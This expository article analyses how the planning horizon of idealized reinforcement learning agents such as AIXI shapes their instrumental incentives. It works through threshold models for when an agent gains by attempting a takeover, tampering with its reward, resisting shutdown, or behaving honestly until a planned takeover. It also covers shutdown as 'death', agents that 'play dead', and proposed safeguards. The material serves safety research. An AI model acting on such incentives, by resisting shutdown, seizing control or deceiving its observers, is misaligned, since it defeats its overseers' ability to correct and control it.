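# Horizon length and instrumental incentives of idealized reinforcement learning agents

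## Reward-maximizing agents and how far ahead they look

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn, by trial and error, to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. Such an agent may have an *instrumental incentive* to do something that earns no reward in itself but raises later reward. For example, staying switched on lets it collect more reward later, and gathering money or computing power, or taking control of the mechanism that issues the reward, may do the same. Most of these gains arrive after a delay, so how much they affect the agent's choice depends on its *horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards it counts. Much of the theory deals with idealized agents, which have unlimited computing power and follow an exact formula, because researchers can sometimes prove what these agents would do, although nobody can build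 them.

### The loop of action and reward

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The agent's *history* $h_{<t}$ is the record of its actions and percepts before step $t$. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history.

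This model treats the agent as separate from its environment, with the two interacting only through actions and percepts. Leike points out that this is accurate for a program playing chess but often false for a machine in the real world, whose hardware is part of the world it acts on. An off switch and a reward channel are also part of that world, so a theory of shutdown or reward tampering has to add them to the model.

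### AIXI

The best-known idealized agent is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, proposed as a mathematical definition of an optimal agent in an unknown environment. At step $t$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor, $\xi$, is the probability that AIXI gives to the percepts $e_t$ to $e_m$ if it takes the actions $a_t$ to $a_m$ after its actual history. It comes from a sum over computer programs:

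$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each program $q$ is a *world-model* that reads actions and prints percepts, including rewards. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor. The agent rules out programs whose output doesn't match the actual history, then predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of the remaining programs in proportion to their weights.

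The bracket $(r_t+\dots+r_m)$ is the total reward from now until step $m$, the last step that counts. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each maximum represents the agent's best choice at that step, given what it will have seen by then. The procedure is called *expectimax* because these two operations alternate in order of time. It produces a tree of responses to everything that might happen. With only two actions and four possible percepts, there are already more than a billion paths over ten steps. The sum over all programs is an even bigger obstacle, because it makes AIXI uncomputable.

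Replacing the mixture $\xi$ with the true environment $\mu$, and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged, gives a different agent, AIμ. AIμ knows its environment and only has to plan, whereas AIXI must also infer which environment it is in. Hutter illustrates the difference with two environments. In each, one choice of first action leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a reward of 0 at every step, but the two actions swap roles between the environments. AIμ collects the full $m$ units of reward in both, while any agent that follows a single fixed rule without knowing which environment it is in gets no reward in one of them.

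This difference affects instrumental incentives. AIμ protects its off switch when doing so raises its expected reward, whereas AIXI does so when its weighted programs predict that it will. Those predictions become accurate for the actions AIXI takes, but not necessarily for actions it never tries. The weights also depend on the reference machine used to measure program length. Hutter considered this dependence slight, but Leike later proved that an unlucky or adversarial choice of weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Any claim about what AIXI would do therefore depends on an assumption about its starting beliefs.

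Recent work tends to define the agent more briefly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in a mixture of all environments in a countable class, where each environment can have any positive starting weight. Hutter's use of program lengths is one way to choose the weights.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

The formula above adds up rewards until step $m$ and then stops. An agent that runs indefinitely cannot simply add up all its future rewards, since the sum may be infinite for good and bad policies alike. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step $k$ by a weight $\gamma_k$, where the weights have a finite total. Leike defines the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ as

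$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value given the history so far. The normalizer $\Gamma_t$ is the total weight from step $t$ onward. Dividing by it makes the value a weighted average of future rewards, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value does too. This division doesn't change the ranking of actions at any one step.

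In the most common scheme, geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a constant *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Then $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. The next reward has a share $1-\gamma$ of the total weight, and each later reward has $\gamma$ times the share of the one before.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists several things a discount factor can reflect: a preference for earlier rewards, uncertainty about when the process will end, and the practical benefit of more stable learning. When it reflects uncertainty about the ending, $\gamma$ is the probability of surviving each step, as Hutter notes. An agent built this way treats the risk of ending as a constant that its actions can't change. An off switch that the agent could guard or disable should therefore be modeled as part of the environment.

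How far ahead does an agent with a given $\gamma$ look? Strictly speaking, for any $\gamma$ above 0 it looks ahead without end, but the distant weights soon become tiny. The *effective horizon* is the number of steps after which the remaining share of the weight is no more than some small $\varepsilon$:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

With geometric discounting, the ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is $\gamma^k$, so the effective horizon is $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\gamma$, rounded up, and is the same at every time step.

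| Discount factor γ | Share of weight on the next reward | Steps until half the weight remains | Steps until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |

Each further 9 in the discount factor lengthens the horizon roughly tenfold, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ looks about ten times as far ahead as one with $\gamma = 0.99$. The horizon also depends on the threshold used to define it. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, remarks that an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ will not plan farther than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. He means the point where a reward's weight has fallen to half, which takes 14 steps for this agent, whereas falling to 1% takes 90.

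These horizons are measured in steps, and a step can be any length of time. The 44 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ take 44 seconds if the agent acts once per second and about six weeks if it acts once per day.

The effective horizon also limits how much distant events can affect a decision. Leike proves that cutting off all rewards from step $m$ onward changes a policy's value by at most $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, if one plan's value over the next 44 steps exceeds another's by more than 0.01, later rewards cannot reverse the order. But if the two plans are level over those 44 steps, later rewards can decide between them, even though they carry very little weight.

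### Ways to limit foresight

Discounting is one of several ways to limit how far ahead an agent looks, and they lead to different behaviour even when their nominal horizon lengths are similar. A small game from Hutter illustrates this. In each cycle, the agent can play *a*, which gives no reward, or *b*. If it first plays *b* in cycle $k$, it receives a reward of $(k-1)/k$ and nothing afterwards. The reward is 0 in the first cycle, 1/2 in the second and 2/3 in the third, approaching 1 in later cycles. Waiting longer always increases the reward, so the agent only has to decide when to play *b*.

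| Limit on foresight | Rewards that count | When the agent plays *b* | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 10 cycles | All up to cycle 10, equally | Cycle 10 | 0.9 |
| Moving window of 2 cycles | This cycle's and the next one's | Never | 0 |
| Episodes of 5 cycles, with a new game in each | The rest of the current episode | Cycle 5 of each episode | 0.8 per episode |
| Geometric discounting, γ = 0.9 | All, each step of delay multiplying by 0.9 | Cycle 4 | 0.75 |
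| One step, γ = 0 | This cycle's only | Cycle 2, if it happens to play *a* first | 0.5 |

With a **fixed lifetime**, the agent counts every reward up to step $m$ equally and ignores all later rewards. Its remaining horizon shrinks by one with each step, so even a long-lived agent becomes short-sighted just before the end. Hutter notes that designers seldom know the lifetime in advance, because how long people let a system run often depends on how well it performs. Raising $m$ without limit does not help in this game, because the agent then postpones *b* forever and earns nothing.

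An agent with a **moving window** also earns nothing, but for a different reason. In cycle 1 it plans to wait once and play *b* in cycle 2. When cycle 2 comes, its window has shifted to include a prize of 2/3 in cycle 3, so it waits again. Chess programs use such windows to keep their search manageable, often with good results, but this agent does not carry out its own plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) calls a policy *time consistent* if it agrees with its previous plans. Geometric discounting always leads to time-consistent policies, while hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience, does not.

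An **episode** is a bounded run of steps, and an episodic agent counts only the rewards of the current one. Whether an agent is episodic is separate from whether the episodes in its environment are independent. Hutter shows that if nothing done in one episode affects the next, an agent that knows its environment acts the same way whatever its horizon, provided the horizon covers a whole episode. The horizon matters when actions in one episode can affect later ones, as they would if the agent could copy itself or change the machine on which the next episode runs. A far-sighted agent would then consider rewards in later episodes, which an episodic agent would ignore.

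**Geometric discounting** has no last step, and the agent's trade-off between present and later rewards stays the same over time. At $\gamma = 0$, it gives a **one-step** agent, which picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward. This is the extreme form of a *myopic* agent, which counts only the next reward or the next few. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, greedily pursuing the next reward in many cases reduces the total reward.

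Some discount schemes make an agent more far-sighted as it ages. If step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, then half the weight remaining at step $k$ lies beyond the next $k$ steps. Hutter compares this to people, who at age $k$ rarely plan for more than perhaps the next $k$ years. The agent's 1% horizon is 99 times its age, so it is 990 steps at step 10 and 99,000 steps at step 1,000. A safety argument that relied on the agent's short initial horizon would soon fail. There is no basis in the theory of AIXI for treating any one of these schemes as correct, and Hutter calls the choice of horizon the model's "only significant arbitrariness".

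### Concern for the future and memory of the past

A short horizon limits which rewards count in a decision, but not what the agent knows. In AIXI's formula, the horizon appears in the bracket of rewards and the history appears in $\xi$, so shortening the horizon leaves the history intact. An AIXI with $\gamma = 0$ still conditions on every percept it has received. It could have an excellent world-model that includes its operators and its off switch, and use that model to choose the action with the best immediate reward.

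Kim and Lee describe an agent, AIQI, in which how far ahead the agent looks is separate from how much of its past it uses. AIQI keeps no model of the environment. It uses its whole history to predict, for each available action, the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally takes a random one. The designer sets $H$, while the history grows without limit. Similarly, an episodic agent may remember all its earlier episodes unless its designer separately chooses to wipe its memory between them.

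How long an agent runs is also independent of how far ahead it looks. An agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ can operate for a million steps and look only about seven steps ahead at each one. An operator may switch off an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ after ten steps, and unless the agent expected this, it will have spent those steps preparing for thousands more. The evaluation organisation METR uses "time horizon" to mean something different again, the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

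### Self-preservation, resources and control of the reward

The general argument for expecting instrumental incentives is older than most of the formal results. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because intelligent systems tend towards certain behaviours whatever their goal. His standard example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. If it is switched off, it plays no more chess, so it gives a very low score to any action that allows the switch-off and will act to prevent it. It will also try to obtain space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, concedes exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

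Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the argument into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He notes that most people have good reason to file tax returns but no drive to do so. How the thesis applies also depends on the agent's circumstances. An agent that lacks an easy way to acquire resources, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may not benefit from trying to acquire them.

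*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes it from reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly specified reward function without interfering with that process. A tampering agent might corrupt the human feedback, the observations from which a program computes the reward, the program's code, or the memory register that holds the result. Omohundro saw the problem in his chess robot, which is told to make its register of wins as large as possible and can increase the number without playing chess. He thought the remedy was to define the goal by what should happen in the world, but a standard reinforcement learner can't use that remedy because its goal is the reward signal itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in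 Reinforcement Learning* (2019) accordingly treats tampering as an instrumental goal, relevant mainly to systems capable enough to use it. One of its hypothetical agents is supposed to find out whether people want rocks or diamonds, but gets more reward by rewriting its own reward function and avoiding correction.

These arguments assume that the agent cares about later outcomes. Bostrom derives self-preservation for an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". He also lists a very high discount rate, which discourages investment, as one reason even a superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped. Neither he nor Omohundro works out how far ahead the agent must look. That depends on how large the later gain is, how long it takes to arrive, and how much reward the agent must give up in the meantime to secure it.

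## When a delayed gain is worth its cost

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of $r$ per step by honest work, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1. It can also attempt a takeover, which here means seizing control of whatever limits its reward. The takeover yields no reward for $k$ steps and then the maximum reward of 1 at every step. This model omits almost everything about how a takeover would happen, but it shows how the delay, the reward for honest work and the horizon trade off.

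An agent that counts the next $m$ steps equally expects $rm$ from honest work and $m-k$ from the takeover. The takeover is better when

$$m-k > rm, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad m > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $k = 100$, the agent gives up 90 units of reward during the delay and then gains an extra 0.1 per step. It needs 900 more steps to break even, so the takeover increases total reward only if $m$ is above 1,000. If the takeover takes one step, $m$ only has to be above 10.

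With geometric discounting, honest work is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$ and the takeover $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. The takeover is better when

$$\gamma^k > r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \gamma > r^{1/k}$$

| Honest reward per step | Delay in steps | Takeover pays if m is above | Takeover pays if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 0.98952 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.99895 |
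| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 0.93303 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 0.99309 |

A horizon of 500 steps rules out the 100-step takeover when honest work yields a reward of 0.9, but not when it yields 0.5. It doesn't rule out either of the one-step takeovers. Whether a horizon length is safe therefore depends on what the agent can do and how well it is already doing.

Both formulas are cases of the condition $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t > r$, where $\Gamma_t$ is the total weight the agent gives to rewards from step $t$ onward. An immediate takeover beats permanent honest work when more than a share $r$ of that weight falls after the delay. The condition does not depend on whether a plan is harmful, so a useful project that earns nothing for $k$ steps has to meet it too. Hutter notes more generally that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

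*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* includes an "adequate temporal horizon" among its conditions for AI systems to seek power. The AI must have enough time to take over and then use the power it gains. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes longer than that. The threshold model also requires enough time for the agent to recover what it gave up along the way. In the 100-step example, the takeover succeeds after 100 steps, but the agent doesn't break even until step 1,000.

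*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that can change what a person wants. Influencing someone takes time that the system could have spent pleasing them as they are. In one example, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist in one step, but this is worth doing only from the third step of influence onward. The paper also proves a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible switch between them. If the best average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. Similarly, in the threshold model, if $r$ is below 1 and success is certain, even a very slow takeover is worthwhile when the horizon is long enough.

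### The chance of failure

Now suppose the takeover succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent earns nothing after a failure. The condition becomes

$$p\,\gamma^k > r$$

For an agent that counts $m$ steps equally, the takeover is worthwhile when $m > pk/(p-r)$, provided $p$ is greater than $r$. With $r = 0.9$ and $k = 100$, lowering the chance of success from 100% to 95% raises the required horizon from 1,000 to 1,900 steps, and the required discount factor from 0.99895 to 0.99946. If the success probability is below $r$, no horizon makes the takeover worthwhile, because $\gamma^k$ is never more than 1. For example, an agent that already earns 0.9 per step won't give that up for an 85% chance of earning 1, however far ahead it looks.

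AIXI estimates $p$ from its weighted world-models. If the estimate is too high, AIXI may attempt a takeover that is likely to fail.

The result also depends on failure being final. If a failed attempt only loses the agent $k$ steps, after which it goes back to work at $r$, the condition is $\gamma^k\,(p+(1-p)r) > r$. The bracket is greater than $r$ for any $p$ above 0, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent will make the attempt even when success is unlikely. With $r = 0.9$, $k = 100$ and a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile once $m$ is above 9,100. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* makes the related point that when an AI is far from certain to succeed, its choice depends on how bad failure would be for it and how much better success would be than the best harmless alternative.

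Whether a takeover is worth its cost also depends on the risk of being shut down while cooperating. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyses an agent that earns the same $r$ per step before and after a takeover but risks being shut down at every step until then. The takeover costs $C$ plus one step's reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% risk per step, cooperating is worth about $50r$ and taking over is worth $99r - C$, so the agent gains from a takeover if $C$ is less than about $49r$. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If failure left the agent with nothing, a takeover with $C = 0$ would need a success chance above 51% at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only above 9% at $\gamma = 0.999$. The risk of shutdown limits the total reward from cooperating, so a longer horizon increases the value of a takeover much more than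 the value of cooperating.

Uncertainty about the delay can also make a takeover more attractive to an agent that discounts future reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward stream that starts after exactly 100 steps keeps 37% of its value. If the delay is equally likely to be 1 step or 199 steps, the average delay is still 100 steps, but the stream keeps 56% of its value on average, because the short delay adds more value than the long one removes. An agent earning 0.5 per step would therefore reject the certain delay and accept the uncertain one.

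### When the incentive is present

In a 1,200-step episode, with $r = 0.9$, $k = 100$ and certain success, an episodic agent at step 1 would get 1,100 units from a takeover and 1,080 from honest work. The takeover's advantage shrinks by 0.1 with each step. At step 201, with 1,000 steps left, the two options are equal, and after that honest work is better, so the incentive exists only in the first 200 steps. An agent whose first opportunity comes at step 300 would not take it, and the incentive never arises if the designer cuts the episode to fewer than 1,000 steps.

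An agent with a moving window of 1,200 steps makes the step-1 comparison at every step, so its incentive is the same whether the opportunity comes at step 1, step 300 or step 300,000. The agent does best to start at once, because waiting one step brings in 0.9 from work but pushes one step of full reward out of the window. In Hutter's game from the previous section, by contrast, a moving window made the agent postpone its prize forever. Geometric discounting also gives a constant incentive, because $\gamma^k$ doesn't depend on the agent's age.

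Some agents become more far-sighted as they age, such as one that gives step $t$ weight $1/(t(t+1))$. If this agent can start a takeover at any time, doing so beats working forever only after step 900, but it does better still by waiting until step 1,849, when it loses less value to the delay before the gain. The discount scheme is time consistent, so an agent that knows its environment plans from step 1 to take over at step 1,849 and works honestly until then. An observer could not tell from its good record over those 1,848 steps whether it planned to keep working honestly.

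### Discounting and a hard cut-off

So far the takeover has cost the agent all its honest reward during the delay. Suppose instead that the agent can prepare it on the side, losing only $c$ per step for $k$ steps. With certain success, the takeover is then worthwhile under geometric discounting if

$$c < (1-r)\,\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}$$

The right-hand side is the most reward the agent will give up per step. The table lists this maximum for $r = 0.9$ and $k = 100$.

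| Limit on foresight | Highest cost per step the agent will pay |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.999 | All 0.9 of its honest reward |
| γ = 0.99 | Just under 0.058 |
| γ = 0.9 | Just under 0.0000027 |
| γ = 0.5 | About 8 × 10⁻³² |
| Cut-off after 200 steps | Just under 0.1 |
| Cut-off after 100 steps | Nothing |

Discounting reduces how much earlier reward the agent will give up for a late gain, but for any $\gamma$ above 0 that amount stays positive. If a takeover requires no sacrifice of reward and two plans are otherwise equal, the agent picks the one that includes the takeover. An agent with a 100-step cut-off gives no weight to rewards after step 100, so it values the two plans equally if the takeover's gain comes after that step.

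Such an agent is indifferent between taking over and refraining, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let "some arbitrary rule" choose between equally good policies. A designer could write a rule that favours ordinary behaviour. The same rule wouldn't help with a discounting agent, because a late gain that requires no sacrifice of earlier reward makes one policy strictly better, so there is no tie to break.

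On a real computer, the difference between steep discounting and a cut-off depends partly on rounding. Standard arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so an advantage of around $10^{-31}$ would usually disappear, and steep discounting would act like a cut-off. The idealized agents make no rounding errors. They will also find gains that require no sacrifice more often than a weaker agent would, because a more capable agent has more ways to prepare a takeover without neglecting its work.

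*Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post, proposes a hard cut-off for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle's utility drops to zero at a set time and stays there, so it gains nothing from a deceptive plan whose benefits come later. The post suggests that such an oracle might even reveal a plan it had worked out, if doing so increased its utility before the cut-off. The oracle would have to track real time, and the post considers giving it a hardware clock driven by a process that nobody can alter, perhaps radioactive decay.

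### Why the size of the reward has to be limited

The thresholds above assume that the agent can receive a reward of at most 1 per step. If a successful takeover yields $R$ per step instead, the condition becomes $p\,\gamma^k R > r$. For any positive $\gamma$ and $p$, a large enough $R$ satisfies this condition, so even the risk of a final failure no longer deters the agent.

A large delayed reward can be worth waiting for even when an agent discounts heavily. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* tested an approximate version of AIμ that could collect 4 at almost every step or wait and collect 1,000 every six steps. The agent took the small rewards when $\gamma$ was 0.4 or less and waited when $\gamma$ was 0.6 or more. Waiting raised its total over 200 steps from 792 to 33,000. At 0.5 its choices were inconsistent, probably because the two plans were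 close in value and its search was inexact. At 0.6 it waited even though only 1% of the discount weight lies beyond 10 steps.

*Two stupid AI alignment ideas*, an amateur's forum post, suggests using steep discounting to make an AI reveal its misalignment in a test. The AI can steal resources to make 10 extra paperclips now, or behave well and turn the Earth into $6 \times 10^{27}$ paperclips next week. With a discount of 35% per hour, next week's paperclips are worth about 0.0002 of a paperclip today, so the AI steals and reveals its misalignment. But if it could finish within 143 hours, only about a day sooner, it would prefer to wait. The post suggests raising the discount rate if the takeover could be faster or the prize larger, which requires the designer to know the limits of both. It also suggests a utility function that levels off as the number of paperclips grows.

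A hard cut-off makes the agent ignore any prize that arrives after it, however large, but the size of earlier prizes still matters. If the takeover is certain to succeed, it is worthwhile when $m > k/(1-r/R)$, and this threshold approaches $k$ as $R$ grows. In the example with $r = 0.9$ and $k = 100$, raising the prize $R$ from 1 to 1,000 per step cuts the required horizon from just over 1,000 steps to 101.

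Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a cap on the reward for this reason. His example is an agent whose reward comes from a paperclip-counting sensor. Even a 1% chance of tampering with the sensor to produce a reading of $10^{10000}$ would be very attractive to this agent. Holtman caps the reward at a high estimate of what honest production could achieve, such as 5,000 paperclips per step. In the threshold model, an agent that honestly makes 4,500 has $r = 0.9$. If it makes only 500, then $r = 0.1$, and a 100-step takeover that is sure to succeed is worthwhile at any horizon above about 111 steps. A cap far above what the agent can honestly earn therefore gives little protection. Holtman acknowledges that it is hard to choose one cap for the agent's whole life, and suggests letting people update it.

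Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends a similar limit on how much an AI values resources. It considers an AI that has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. If the AI valued resources in proportion to their amount, then even if it were certain of being paid, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. With a utility function that levels off, a promise worth $394, or about 10 cents a day, is enough in Forethought's main example, however much a rebellion would bring in. The AI's choice then depends mostly on which outcome is more likely, much as it depends on comparing $p$ with $r$ in the threshold model. The limit doesn't protect against an AI that is almost certain it would win.

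### Holtman's short-time-horizon agent

Holtman also describes a short-time-horizon agent, which limits foresight directly. It is an example of what he calls counterfactual planning, in which an agent chooses its actions by planning in a model that its designers have deliberately made different from the real world. The agent learns to predict its environment as accurately as it can, but it plans in a model that ends after $N$ steps. It takes the best plan's first action in the real world, then plans again from the new state. It repeats this indefinitely, so its $N$-step planning window keeps moving forward.

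Holtman claims that limiting the agent's horizon to $N$ steps has three safety benefits. First, the agent will never start a long-term plan to build up capabilities that pay off only after more than $N$ steps, which makes it easier for overseers to interpret its actions and foresee bad outcomes. Second, the reward function is easier to write, because a mistake about events in the far future has no immediate effect on safety. Third, in an all-out fight with the agent, people could exploit its short-sightedness, for instance by preparing a countermeasure that takes effect after $N$ steps, which the agent would do nothing to prevent.

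The first claim holds for investments whose whole return comes after step $N$, except those that sacrifice no reward, where the tie-breaking rule decides. It doesn't cover investments that start to yield rewards sooner. When $N$ is between $k$ and $k/(1-r)$, the agent can foresee the rewards of a takeover, but they are too small to make up for the reward it would sacrifice. Above $k/(1-r)$, a takeover that is certain to succeed is worthwhile, and because the window moves, it stays worthwhile for as long as the agent runs. Setting $N$ safely therefore requires an estimate of the fastest takeover available to the agent, and that estimate has to stay correct as the agent learns. At $r = 0.9$, if the agent learns to do in one step what used to take 100, the highest safe value of $N$ falls from 1,000 to 10.

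## Self-preservation, shutdown and death

An agent that resists shutdown gives up some reward now to avoid losing the reward it would collect later by staying on, much as an agent that attempts a takeover gives up some reward now to gain more later. Calculating the size of that loss requires knowing what shutdown itself is worth to the agent. AIXI's formula already assigns shutdown a value, through a feature that was introduced for purely technical reasons.

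### Death as missing probability

AIXI predicts its next percept with a weighted mixture of programs. Some of these programs print a few percepts and then nothing more, for instance because they get stuck in a loop. Such a program adds its weight to the history so far but not to any continuation, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than 1. A function that allows this shortfall is called a *semimeasure*. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so they can't be removed in advance.

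Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Under a model $\nu$, the probability of death at step $t$ is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

An agent dies when the environment returns no percept after its action. Its policy can choose an action only from a history that ends in a percept, so the agent can never act again. A permanent shutdown by operators counts as death. If programs with 90% of the remaining weight predict some next percept and programs with the other 10% output nothing more, the agent acts as if it had a 10% chance of dying.

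AIXI's formula has no term for death, but death still has a definite value. Martin and colleagues prove this by constructing a second environment in which the missing probability goes to an extra percept that carries a reward of 0 and repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, so the agent treats death as an endless series of zero rewards, even if its designers could find no explicit representation of death in it.

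### The sign of the reward

Death, as an endless run of zero rewards, can be better or worse for an agent than the alternatives. Martin and colleagues analyse AIμ, an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above zero. If rewards are bounded and always negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes the agent from self-preserving to suicidal.

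Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Here the constant affects only the rewards that the agent lives to receive, while the value of death stays at zero. A designer can remove the effect by adding an explicit death state to the environment and shifting its reward by the same constant.

Neither theorem depends on a long horizon. An agent that takes a fatal action loses even the current step's reward, so an AIμ with $\gamma = 0$ also avoids it if another action offers some reward at once. If all rewards have the same sign, that sign determines whether the agent avoids or seeks death, and the horizon determines how much reward it will give up to do so. If rewards can have either sign, the horizon can also affect whether the agent avoids or seeks death. Suppose an agent expects −0.5 per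 step for 10 steps and 0.5 per step after that. It prefers immediate death if $\gamma$ is below 0.933 and prefers to live if $\gamma$ is higher.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent that became competent enough to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would pose its own safety risk and would need a fairly safe way to destroy itself. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) adds that such an agent would be fairly safe but not very useful, since it would shut down instead of working.

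Gunter and colleagues also ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. They prove that if all policies within a given margin of optimal shut down within $N$ steps on average, then all policies within half that margin in a sufficiently similar environment shut down within $N+1$ steps on average. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can return. A tiny change to the environment can create such a state.

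*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the goal of shutting down can fail. An agent that has learned to treat steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves may stay on to keep taking them.

According to Gunter and colleagues, a high discount rate is one of the features that can make an objective encourage shutdown. Discounting can't do this alone when rewards are positive, because staying on still has some value at any $\gamma$ above 0. But a lower $\gamma$ reduces the bonus needed to make the agent shut down. An agent that earns 0.5 per step will accept an immediate bonus of 1 for shutting down if $\gamma$ is below 0.5, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bonus has to exceed 50.

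### Is the missing probability really death?

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. A program that stops producing output may be a hypothesis that no longer makes predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance instead. The agent considers every way of spreading this probability over possible continuations and values each policy by the worst case. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is an endless run of zeros, so the agent behaves exactly as it would under the death interpretation.

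The two interpretations differ under other reward ranges. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 earns 1, while action 2 earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. They weight the reward at step $t$ by $2^{-t}$. If silence means death, always choosing action 1 is better, with a value of 1 compared with 2/3 for always choosing action 2. If silence means ignorance, even the worst continuation brings 1 per step, which raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3 and makes it the better policy.

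The agent's suicidal behavior also depends on the death interpretation. With rewards in [−1, 0], the worst continuation brings −1 forever, so an agent that assumed the worst would avoid the silence that Martin and colleagues' agent seeks. Adding a constant to every reward would no longer change the agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that this pessimism is justified, and they mention a third option of ignoring the silent programs and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Such an agent would never predict death of this kind, though it could still learn that being switched off leads to a long run of low rewards.

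### Growing confidence in survival

AIμ knows how dangerous its environment is, but AIXI has to estimate the danger from a history in which it has always survived. Suppose the true environment kills AIXI with probability 1% at each step. AIXI's mixture also includes a safe counterpart, which predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops producing them. Each step AIXI survives is slight evidence for the safe version and multiplies the odds of the true environment against it by 0.99. The odds fall to 37% of their initial value after 100 steps and to about 0.004% after 1,000.

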